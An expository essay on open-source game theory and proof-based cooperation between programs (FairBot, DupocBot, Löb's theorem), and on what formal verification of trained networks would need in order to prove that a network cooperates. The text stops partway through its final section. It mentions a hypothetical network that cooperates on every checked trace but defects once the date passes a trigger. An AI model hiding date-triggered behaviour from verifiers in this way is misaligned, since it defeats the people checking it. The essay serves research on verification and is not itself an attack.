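# What proof-based cooperation would demand of formal verification of trained networks

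## Programs that read each other, and proofs about networks

Open-source game theory studies games whose players are computer programs that can read one another's code. Its best-known results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which classical theory predicts that both players will act against their common interest. Two programs can avoid that outcome if each can prove what the other will do. Most programs in this literature are a few lines of handwritten code. Current AI systems are neural networks, which are trained rather than written by hand, and proofs about them belong to a different field, formal verification.

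### The dilemma, and the version with code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does. But each does best of all by keeping the space closed while the other opens up, and worst by opening alone. With 3 for the best result and 0 for the worst, the payoffs look like this, the row player's first:

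| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the order of the four numbers matters. Each player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 2.

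If the same two players met repeatedly, each could punish a defection in a later round, and cooperation could become stable. A one-shot game has no later round. As van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) point out in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, each player would like to make its commitment to cooperate depend on the other's, and the difficulty lies in defining such a conditional commitment precisely.

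When players exchange code, each hands in a program instead of a choice. A computer runs both programs, gives each one the text of the other as input, and plays the actions they output. Every program must halt and output C or D, whatever text it receives; otherwise the game has no outcome. Choosing among programs is itself a larger game, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that game, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, count software, company bylaws and the weights of an AI model among the things that can serve as programs.

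The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other player has submitted an exact copy of its text, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and credit it to Howard and McAfee, who each described it before Tennenholtz did. Two copies of CliqueBot form a program equilibrium. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, even a version that differs by one character, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who deviated gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to deviate.

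Code exchange makes mutual cooperation a possible equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, since neither player gains by switching programs when both programs always output D. Tennenholtz proved more generally that, in any game with finitely many strategies, program equilibria can reach every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

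CliqueBot is also what Barasz and colleagues call unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a counterpart that defects against it. But it accepts very few counterparts. According to van der Hoek and colleagues, Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces in the source code turn a program into a different "type" without changing what it does. Two people who independently had the same idea but formatted it differently would get 1 each. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason. One could give it a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to work out in advance, outside the program, which texts belong on the list.

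An identity test would be even less useful for neural networks. Two networks trained from different random starting points usually differ in almost every parameter, even when they give similar answers, and one more training step produces a different file.

Programs cannot in general test for the same behaviour instead of the same text, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. But a player in this game only needs to know what its counterpart will do in this one encounter. Barasz and colleagues used this idea to build FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it is provable that the counterpart cooperates with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other.

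### Why proof, when one could test

Proof is a laborious way to find out what a program does. The usual way is to run it on some examples. Duclaux and colleagues explain why this fails in a game between programs. If one player can observe only how the counterpart behaves on a list of test inputs, the counterpart's designer can swap in a program that gives the same answers on the whole list but defects in the real encounter. The observer's program cannot respond to a change it cannot detect, so tests can deter a defector only if the real encounter looks just like a test. They prove that when both players can always make such undetectable substitutions, the outcomes of (non-random) program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection, as if neither player had shown any code.

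The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception to the rule that tests prove nothing general: a function with finitely many inputs can be proved correct by trying them all. This is rarely practical. About 10^1888 different images are possible in the format of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, which uses 28 by 28 pixels and 256 levels of grey.

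A formal proof, in the definition of Harrison (2008), in *Formal Proof—Theory and Practice*, is a proof in a precise artificial language that permits only a fixed repertoire of steps, so that a mechanical process can check it. Hales (2008), in *Formal Proof*, gives a very small specimen. Define 1 as the successor of 0, written S(0), and 2 as S(1). The definition of addition states that adding 0 changes nothing and that a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

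1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2,

and every equals sign rests on a definition. Nothing in the chain appeals to intuition, which makes formal proofs tedious to write and easy for a machine to check. The checker does not have to trust whoever produced the proof. That matters between players with opposed interests, because a proof is just as good when it comes from the counterpart.

A proof system defines what counts as such a chain through a language for statements, some axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from those already proved. Hales describes HOL Light, a system in practical use that has three mathematical axioms and ten rules of inference. Duclaux and colleagues have their programs reason in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic, with two added symbols for the actions C and D and an axiom about them. They measure a proof's length by its number of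 symbols, and they rely on soundness, the property that everything the system proves is true. Without soundness, a program could prove that its counterpart cooperates when the counterpart actually defects.

A true statement may also have no proof short enough to find. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the example of DefectBot, a program that ignores its input and returns D. It obviously defects against everybody, but no proof of this fits into ten characters, though one would easily fit into a billion.

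DefectBot also shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs without testing any. Its only instruction is "return D", and every path through the program executes it. The argument for CliqueBot was similar and only slightly longer. Both proofs are short because a person wrote the rule down, and the reason for the program's behaviour is in its text.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a program too, though the reason for a given answer is much harder to find in it. In the basic design that Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use for their definitions, the input is a list of numbers x₀, and each layer i turns the list it receives into a new one:

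xᵢ = σ(Wᵢ xᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ).

Here Wᵢ is a table of numbers that multiply the incoming values, Bᵢ is a list of numbers to add, and σ is a simple fixed function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. The last list is the output N(x). It might contain one score for each possible label, in which case the label with the highest score is the network's answer. The architecture is the number of layers, their sizes, and how they connect. The numbers in every Wᵢ and Bᵢ are the parameters, and people usually call all of them the weights.

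Engineers choose a network's architecture, but a separate program, called an optimiser, sets the weights. It typically starts with random weights, runs the network on training examples, measures the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce it, then repeats the process many times with the updated weights. The trained network may classify images or hold a conversation very well, but it contains no line of the form "if the texts match, cooperate". Levine writes that even the engineers who design such systems often cannot understand their thought process, except by reading the text that a system produces while it reasons.

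None of this makes proof impossible in principle. For these games, a network's source code consists of its architecture, its weights, and the arithmetic the machine uses to multiply and add. Together these determine the network's output on any input, just as CliqueBot's code determines CliqueBot's output. The arithmetic matters because computers round numbers. Verification tools often treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network uses rounded ones, as Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) warn in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which defines a formal language for statements about networks. A proof about the exact version need not hold for the program that runs.

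Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that deep learning systems largely lack formal guarantees on their behaviour, and that verifying neural networks remains an open problem despite years of effort.

### The form of a verification claim

Researchers who do prove things about networks nearly always prove statements of one form:

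for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies outside a forbidden set S.

*Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019) gives the example of a network that steers a machine, where X could be the machine's valid states and S the control actions that engineers know to be unsafe. A verifier is software that tries to prove or refute a claim of this kind. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice look for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lands in S. Failing to find one does not prove the claim, because the verifier must establish that none exists.

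*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) includes an example small enough to verify by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and the claim is that its output y is always greater than −5. Its two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and y is minus their sum. Whatever the sign of x₁ + x₂, one unit outputs its absolute value and the other outputs 0, so y = −|x₁ + x₂|. Since x₁ + x₂ is always between −4 and 4, y is never below −4, and the claim holds for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

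Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other property. A network is locally robust at a given input x₀ if its answer stays the same for every input within a small distance ε of x₀. This usually means changing no single number in the input by more than ε. The set X is then a small box around x₀, and S contains every output in which some other label scores at least as high as the original one. *FAME* (2026) uses the example of a handwritten 7, for which the claim is that "7" keeps the highest score however one alters the pixels within the limit. Even if each pixel of a 28-by-28 image may move by only one grey level up or down, the box holds up to about 10^374 different images, so a verifier has to reason about the whole box at once.

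A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to do the calculation. Let its labels be C and D, with these scores:

- score for C: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- score for D: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At x₀ = (0.8, 0.3), the scores for C and D are 0.5 and 0, so the answer is C. For ε = 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.7 and x₂ is at most 0.4, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.3. The score for C is therefore at least 0.3 while the score for D stays at 0, which proves that the network is robust at x₀. For ε = 0.3, the network is not robust at x₀, because the larger box contains the point (0.5, 0.6), where the scores are 0 and 0.1 and the answer is D.

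Both results concern the same network. Someone who has only the proof for ε = 0.1 knows that the network outputs C throughout one small box, but not what it outputs for (0.5, 0.6), where it defects.

Suppose a program plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a network of realistic size, whose input includes the program's source code. If the program works like FairBot, it will cooperate only after finding a proof of some sentence about the network, or after checking a certificate, which is evidence about the network that the other side supplies. Which sentence does the program need, and can anyone prove it? Any candidate must rule out defection by every network with the same certificate, and the proof for ε = 0.1 fails this test.

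## FairBot and DupocBot: cooperation by proof

For small handwritten programs, the sentence to prove can simply be "the counterpart cooperates with me". FairBot cooperates exactly when this sentence has a proof. Against CooperateBot, a program that returns C whatever it reads, the proof is short and FairBot cooperates. FairBot against another FairBot is harder, because each program's action depends on a proof about the other's action.

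If two programs avoid proofs by running each other's code and copying the answer, they never finish, as Barasz and colleagues point out, because each run starts another. Two copies of a FairBot with a limited proof search do cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though proof search seems to invite the same regress. When Critch and colleagues described this FairBot to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty and gave them about five minutes to discuss it, around 95% predicted that the search would run out and both copies would defect.

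### Two FairBots, line by line

FairBot searches for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA). Sentences in PA are only about numbers, but assigning a number to every sentence and every proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. □P denotes the arithmetical sentence "PA has a proof of P". Levine distinguishes □P, which can itself appear in a PA proof, from the claim that PA proves P, which is made about PA from outside.

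Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, links the two:

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The premise □P → P means "if P is provable, then P". Anyone who trusts PA believes this for every P, but PA can prove it only for those P that it can also prove. If P is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

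For FairBots, the premise comes from the source code. Suppose two people independently write FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Barasz and colleagues show that PA proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does, and this follows from its code.
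2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem, applied to line 4.

So PA has a proof that FairBot₁ cooperates. FairBot₂ finds it and cooperates, and FairBot₁ does the same with the proof about FairBot₂.

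Unlike CliqueBot, these programs don't compare texts, so the two authors can use different programming languages and different ways of numbering proofs. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both contain a common core in which the five lines can be proved.

The outcome depends on which action a proof triggers. Critch and colleagues also define CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. Repeating the five lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CupodBots defect against each other. CupodBot therefore does worse against its own copy than DupocBot, which defects by default.

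### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how much of the argument is about the players and how much is about logic. It uses three properties of provability:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves P, then PA also proves □P. Checking a proof is a mechanical computation, and PA can reproduce it.
- **Distribution:** PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because one can append a proof of P to a proof of P → Q and conclude Q.
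- **Inner necessitation:** PA proves □P → □□P, which is the first property stated within PA.

The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, supplies a sentence Ψ for which PA proves Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P). In words, Ψ amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now suppose that PA proves □P → P. Then PA also proves the following:

1. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → P), from the definition of Ψ by necessitation and distribution.
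2. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □P), by distribution.
3. □Ψ → □□Ψ, by inner necessitation.
4. □Ψ → □P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □Ψ → P, from line 4 and the premise □P → P.
6. Ψ, since line 5 is exactly what Ψ amounts to.
7. □Ψ, from line 6 by necessitation.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

The premise is used only at line 5. Every other step is about PA and stays the same whichever programs are playing. In the game, P is "both programs cooperate", so line 5 requires that each program cooperates if a proof of cooperation exists. PA has to prove this from their source code alone. For FairBot the proof is short, because the code only searches for a proof of cooperation and cooperates if it finds one. Another program might cooperate in the same circumstances but have code so tangled that nobody could derive this from it, and Löb's theorem would then give no result for that program.

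### Soundness, and a more prudent program

FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound. It cooperates only when it finds a proof in PA that its counterpart cooperates with it. Soundness means that everything PA proves is true, so the counterpart does cooperate.

The argument makes no assumption about how the counterpart works or what its author wanted. If the certificate is a proof that the counterpart cooperates with FairBot, a counterpart that has it cannot defect in that encounter. FairBot's only mistake is to defect against a cooperative counterpart when it finds no proof. Critch and colleagues count this as a merit because it rewards programs that are easy to analyse rather than "spaghetti code".

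Barasz and colleagues do see a weakness in FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, though it could have defected and got 3. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with a counterpart X only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, since the first condition guarantees that X cooperates.

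The case where X is FairBot shows why the second proof needs a stronger system. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but an inconsistent system would also prove "DefectBot cooperates", since it proves every sentence. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot's search fails. PA+1 can, because it adds the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot therefore meets the second condition, and the first follows by a Löbian loop like the one above, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate in the same way, but they could not if PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA.

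### A budget for the search

FairBot in this form cannot play the game, because its search never ends if no proof exists. DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", stops after the proofs of at most k symbols:

```
DupocBot(k), given the counterpart's code X:
    for every string s of at most k symbols:
        if s is a proof that X cooperates with DupocBot(k): return C
    return D
```

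Against itself, DupocBot(k) needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, supplied one. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k symbols". The theorem makes these assumptions about the proof system S:

- S is a first-order system, like PA, and can represent every computable function.
- S can write the number k in roughly log k symbols, as binary notation does.
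- Proofs in S may introduce abbreviations and use them later.

Critch also needs a computable function E, the proof expansion function, which bounds the length of the proofs needed for inner necessitation. If P has a proof of at most k symbols, then S can prove this fact in at most E(k) symbols, and S proves this implication.

Now let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows faster than E(c · log k) for every constant c. The theorem states:

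if S proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k̂.

The proof follows the same eight lines as before, but each step now has a price in symbols:

| Step | Length of the resulting proof |
|---|---|
| Combine a proof of P → Q (a symbols) with a proof of P (b symbols) | a + b + a constant |
| Apply a proof of "φ(k) for all k" (N symbols) to one particular k | 2N + log k + a constant |
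| Prove that a given proof of k symbols exists | E(k) |

The self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)", where g grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). At line 4, the assembled proof of p(k) must fit into f(k) symbols, and at line 7, the proof of the self-referential sentence must fit into g(k) symbols. Both conditions hold for all sufficiently large k. The second holds because line 6 proves the sentence for all large k at once, in a proof of fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k symbols.

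For two copies of DupocBot(k), p(k) is "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)" and f(k) is k. Critch expects E(k) to be proportional to k in proof systems designed for easy checking. The condition on f then requires only that k grow faster than any multiple of log k, which it does.

The theorem's premise follows from the four lines of code. If a proof of at most k symbols exists, the loop finds that proof or an earlier one, because it checks every string up to that length, and the third line then returns C. This reasoning treats k as a variable, so one short proof covers every value of k. The theorem then implies mutual cooperation for every k above the threshold. DupocBot is unexploitable at any k, because the argument for unexploitability requires only that the proof system be sound.

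CIMCIC, another of Critch and colleagues' programs, needs to prove only the weaker sentence "if I cooperate, then the counterpart cooperates". It is still unexploitable, because if it cooperates, the proved sentence implies that the counterpart does too. For large k it cooperates with its own copy and with DupocBot. Critch and colleagues also describe a version of DupocBot for programs that act at random. It cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that the counterpart cooperates with probability at least q. Two copies with q = 0.99 both cooperate at least 98% of the time if k is large. The guarantee is also weaker, since a counterpart proved to cooperate with probability at least 0.99 may still defect up to 1% of the time.

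### How large is large enough?

"For large k" means that a threshold exists, without specifying its value. One open problem Levine lists for the field is to find an explicit value of k above which two copies cooperate, for one particular proof system and one way of encoding proofs. He suggests starting with a weak system and two explicit programs, and tabulating the smallest k at which cooperation appears.

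The known arguments may guarantee cooperation only at very large budgets. In their computer-checked version of the theorem, Duclaux and colleagues prove a degree-16 polynomial upper bound on the proof length needed for inner necessitation, instead of assuming that this length is proportional to k. The bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is a power of log k, and k eventually outgrows every power of log k. But (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays above k until k is about 3 × 10³², so a guarantee based on this comparison alone would begin only there. The smallest budget at which two DupocBots cooperate may be far lower.

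The proof budget also has to be large enough for the counterpart's program. In Duclaux and colleagues' system, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and that sentence has to name the counterpart's program. Critch's most general theorem accounts for this. It covers programs he calls G-fair, which cooperate whenever the other's cooperation can be proved within k + G(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the other's source code. Two G-fair programs cooperate even if they differ in their code and in k, provided that both values of k are large enough and G grows fast enough. Specifically, G(ℓ) must exceed 6f(2^ℓ) for some f that grows more slowly than k but faster than E(c · log k) for every c. If E(k) is proportional to k, f(k) can be (log₂ k)², which gives G(ℓ) > 6ℓ². For a counterpart of 1,000 symbols, the budget must then exceed k by more than 6 million symbols.

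Searching through all strings in order is impractical. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ strings of length 100. But the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Someone else can therefore find the proof and supply it as a certificate, which DupocBot only has to check. Critch and colleagues also conjectured that two DupocBots with a cleverer search could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

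### The outcomes in Lean

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand. In 2026 researchers began to put them into Lean, a programming language for mathematics with a small kernel that checks every step of a proof. A Lean library that includes Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Löb's theorem already existed and is listed in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026) covers nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. People first proved the outcome of every pair by hand in Lean. An automated system of AI agents then proved 40 of them again without help.

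Duclaux and colleagues followed this in November 2026 with a larger formalisation of about 159,000 lines, most of which AI agents wrote over two months. About 96,000 of these lines prove inner necessitation with its bound. A reader still has to accept ten definitions to rely on the results, such as what counts as the length of a proof. They settled 69 of the 78 pairs that their twelve programs form.

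One result answers a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, which is what happens when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k). Swapping C and D in the text of one program gives the text of the other, which suggests that they play opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to defect and CupodBot would have to cooperate. Critch and colleagues conjectured this outcome but could not prove it, because swapping C and D in the rest of the text did not swap them in the proof checker inside the two programs.

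Duclaux and colleagues removed the obstacle by choosing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system adds two symbols, for C and D, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A search for a proof of a sentence therefore succeeds exactly when a search for a proof of the same sentence with the symbols exchanged does.

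Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. Exchanging C and D in both programs turns each into the other and reverses both actions, so CupodBot plays the opposite of a and DupocBot plays the opposite of b. This is the same match, so b must be the opposite of a. Since DupocBot is unexploitable, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0.

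The formal work also exposed a mistake about a program only a few lines long. Critch and colleagues had defined DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the counterpart defects", and stated that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, for large k, DIMCID defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects makes the condition "if I cooperate" false, and an implication with a false condition is true. Such a proof therefore leads in a few steps to a proof of the implication DIMCID searches for, which makes DIMCID defect. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so DIMCID defects whatever its counterpart does.

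### When a search fails

In all nine open pairs, the difficulty is that a program would have to prove that another program's search fails. Unlike a successful search, which produces a proof that anyone can check, a failed search leaves nothing comparable. One can always prove the failure by going through all the candidate proofs, but the resulting proof may be far longer than k.

An example is DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its counterpart is CupodBot(k). DupocBot is a different program, so CupodTrollBot searches all proofs of up to k symbols, finds no such proof, and cooperates. DupocBot cooperates too if it can prove, also in at most k symbols, that this search fails and that CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates. Otherwise it defects against a cooperative counterpart.

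Duclaux and colleagues show that such short proofs of failure cannot exist in every case. One counterexample is a program that searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It cannot find one, because it would then cooperate, and a sound system would have proved something false. So the search fails and the program defects. If this failure had a proof of at most k symbols, that proof would show that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

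This does not settle the nine pairs, where a short proof of failure might still exist. Those pairs depend on how long certain consistency proofs must be. For any fixed n, the system can prove by a finite check that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that such a proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0, but nobody knows whether about n symbols are enough. If the required proof of failure fit within the budget in one of the open pairs, about n symbols would be enough, at least for this proof system.

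PrudentBot has the same problem once its search has a budget. Its second condition often requires a proof that the counterpart's search fails, which is why the unlimited version needed PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues explain that when the search is limited, only a larger budget helps, not a stronger proof system. Their PrudentBot(k) looks for both proofs within k symbols. Whether it cooperates with its own copy or with DupocBot(k) depends on the same open question, and if the proofs of failure need more than k symbols, both sides defect.

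All the programs in these results are short. The longest of Duclaux and colleagues' twelve has fewer than a dozen lines, including a helper program, and the proof-searching ones consist of one search and two possible actions. The premise of Löb's theorem is therefore easy to prove here. A proof that DupocBot cooperates if it finds a proof has to cover only four lines of code, and it stays the same length however large k is.

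## What must be proved when the counterpart is a network

Suppose an unchanged DupocBot(k) plays against a trained network N. DupocBot still cooperates only if it finds, or receives, a proof of at most k symbols that N cooperates with it. Its four lines of code don't require the counterpart to be handwritten, and PA can express statements about N's source code as it can about any other program's.

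Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a "representational bottleneck" in feeding one network's weights into another. Doing so takes too much computation, and it has no clear meaning, partly because many different sets of weights represent the same behaviour. They instead have language models write the players as source code and interpret the other players' code, and they tested this on coordination games and a cooperative grid-world task. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had the same idea slightly earlier. The player in such a game is the written program, so nobody has to predict the network that wrote it. But a language model interprets code only approximately, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and its reading of a program is not a proof.

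If N is itself the player, the proof has to be about N. Duclaux and colleagues list the gap between their toy programs and large networks among the problems that remain. The three steps below are therefore inferences from the definitions, not published results, except where a source is given.

### One fixed input

Let d be the complete text of DupocBot(k). In the simplest arrangement N receives d and nothing else, computes one pass through its layers, and outputs a score for C and a score for D. The higher score decides, and nothing is random. DupocBot then needs a proof of

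N(d) = C,

which is a statement about one input.

One can prove it by running N and writing down every step. For the two-input network used earlier, with the input (0.8, 0.3), the record is:

1. 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. This is the score for C.
2. 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and ReLU(−0.5) = 0. This is the score for D.
3. 0.5 > 0, so the output is C.

Such a record is an execution trace. Each line follows from the rules of arithmetic or from the definition of ReLU, so PA can prove it. Duclaux and colleagues likewise observe that when a program runs its counterpart, a successful simulation is a concrete computational proof of what the counterpart does. A larger network has a longer trace but no new kinds of steps.

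DupocBot needs no robustness proof here. Its text reaches N unaltered, so it doesn't matter what N would output for slightly different texts. A network with this certificate cannot defect on d, because the trace proves what N does there. It could still defect against DupocBot(k + 1), whose code may differ from d in a single digit, so that encounter needs its own trace.

N reads d as data instead of running DupocBot, and it finishes after a fixed number of operations, so there is no infinite regress either. DupocBot checks the trace and cooperates, and both players get 2.

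But the trace protects only a player that checks it, and N does no checking. N outputs C because its weights happen to map d to C. If N also outputs C on a text that closely resembles d but always returns D, the author of that text gets 3 and N gets 0.

Language models usually choose their words at random, with probabilities computed from the scores. If N chooses between C and D this way, a trace can still prove that it cooperates with probability 0.995, for example, which is enough for the version of DupocBot that requires 0.99. If N first writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning and always takes the highest-scoring token, the trace becomes roughly 1,000 times as long. If N samples those tokens, its probability of cooperating is a sum over all the reasoning it might write, which is far too much to trace. The players can avoid this by fixing the random number generator's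 seed in advance and treating it as part of the input, which makes N deterministic again.

### Inputs that nobody has fixed

A deployed network rarely receives d alone. Its input may also contain instructions, an earlier conversation, the date, or results from a search engine. If c stands for this additional context, N's action depends on both c and d. When DupocBot doesn't know c, it needs a proof of

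for every context c in a set S, N(c, d) = C.

This has the form of an ordinary verification claim. The inputs are all combinations of d with a context in S, and the forbidden outputs are those in which D wins.

Some sets of contexts are small enough to cover with one trace per context. If only the date can vary, and only within ten years, about 3,650 traces are enough. Free text allows too many contexts for this. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of possible texts grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ten free tokens already allow about 10⁴⁷ contexts. A verifier that sees only inputs and outputs needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are inputs, since the network might misbehave on the one input the verifier didn't try. Agarwal and colleagues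 conclude that practical verification needs structured sets, such as all texts that follow a certain pattern, so that one argument can cover many texts together.

A verifier that reads the weights can make such arguments, as the earlier example with boxes showed. We partly know how far they can go for a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes each position of a text by weighing information from other positions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies encoders, which read a whole text and return one value, and examines how hard it is to decide whether any text produces a given output. In the game, this means deciding whether there is any context in which N defects.

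| Restriction on the transformer or its input | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|
| None, or number precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length | Undecidable |
| Texts of at most n tokens, with n counted in full towards the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Texts of at most n tokens, with n given in binary notation | NEXPTIME-complete |
| A fixed number of bits for every number, texts of any length | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

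"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers correctly for every such transformer. For NP-complete problems, anyone with an example can quickly check a "yes" answer, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. For NEXPTIME-hard problems, it is proven that every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Other variants are no easier to verify. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) finds that verification is EXPSPACE-complete, and so can require exponential memory, for transformers in which each position draws on exactly one other. It also cites a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for softmax attention, the kind language models normally use, if precision is finite but unbounded. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) identifies only a few works on verifying transformers, and the examples it gives study robustness.

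These results are about the time or memory needed to find an answer. DupocBot can leave that work to whoever supplies the certificate, but the proof still has to fit into k symbols. NP-completeness also has a consequence for proof length. A single trace can prove that N defects in some context, but no comparable example can prove that N cooperates in every context. If every true claim that a network always cooperates had a proof of length polynomial in n and the size of the network, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe to be false. So some networks very probably cooperate in every context although no reasonably short proof of it exists. For transformers with a fixed number of bits and texts of any length, we can show that such cases exist without relying on any unproved assumption.

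These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify. The hardness proof in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* relies on transformers that encode very large counters, and the paper suggests looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters.

The players can also agree to make S smaller. If a referee guarantees that N receives d and nothing else, one trace is enough again. Otherwise S has to include whatever N will actually receive. For example, a network that defects only when the date in its input is later than 1 January 2027 has a valid trace of cooperation for every earlier day.

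### When N should cooperate because of a proof

So far, nobody has examined why N cooperates. To be as safe as DupocBot, N would have to make its cooperation depend on DupocBot's.

Critch and colleagues consider whether their results would also hold for agents that form beliefs by machine learning instead of proof. Such an agent would need a language as expressive as the proof system in the bounded theorem. It would also have to derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they require. They write that we should not expect agents without some of these abilities to behave as the theorems predict.

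The most direct way to give N these abilities is to let it read proofs. Suppose that N receives d together with a string s. Call s valid if it is a proof, of at most k symbols, that DupocBot(k) cooperates with N. Suppose also that the rules of the game guarantee N a valid string whenever one exists. Two statements then matter:

- **(a)** For every valid s, N(d, s) = C.
- **(b)** For every other s, N(d, s) = D.

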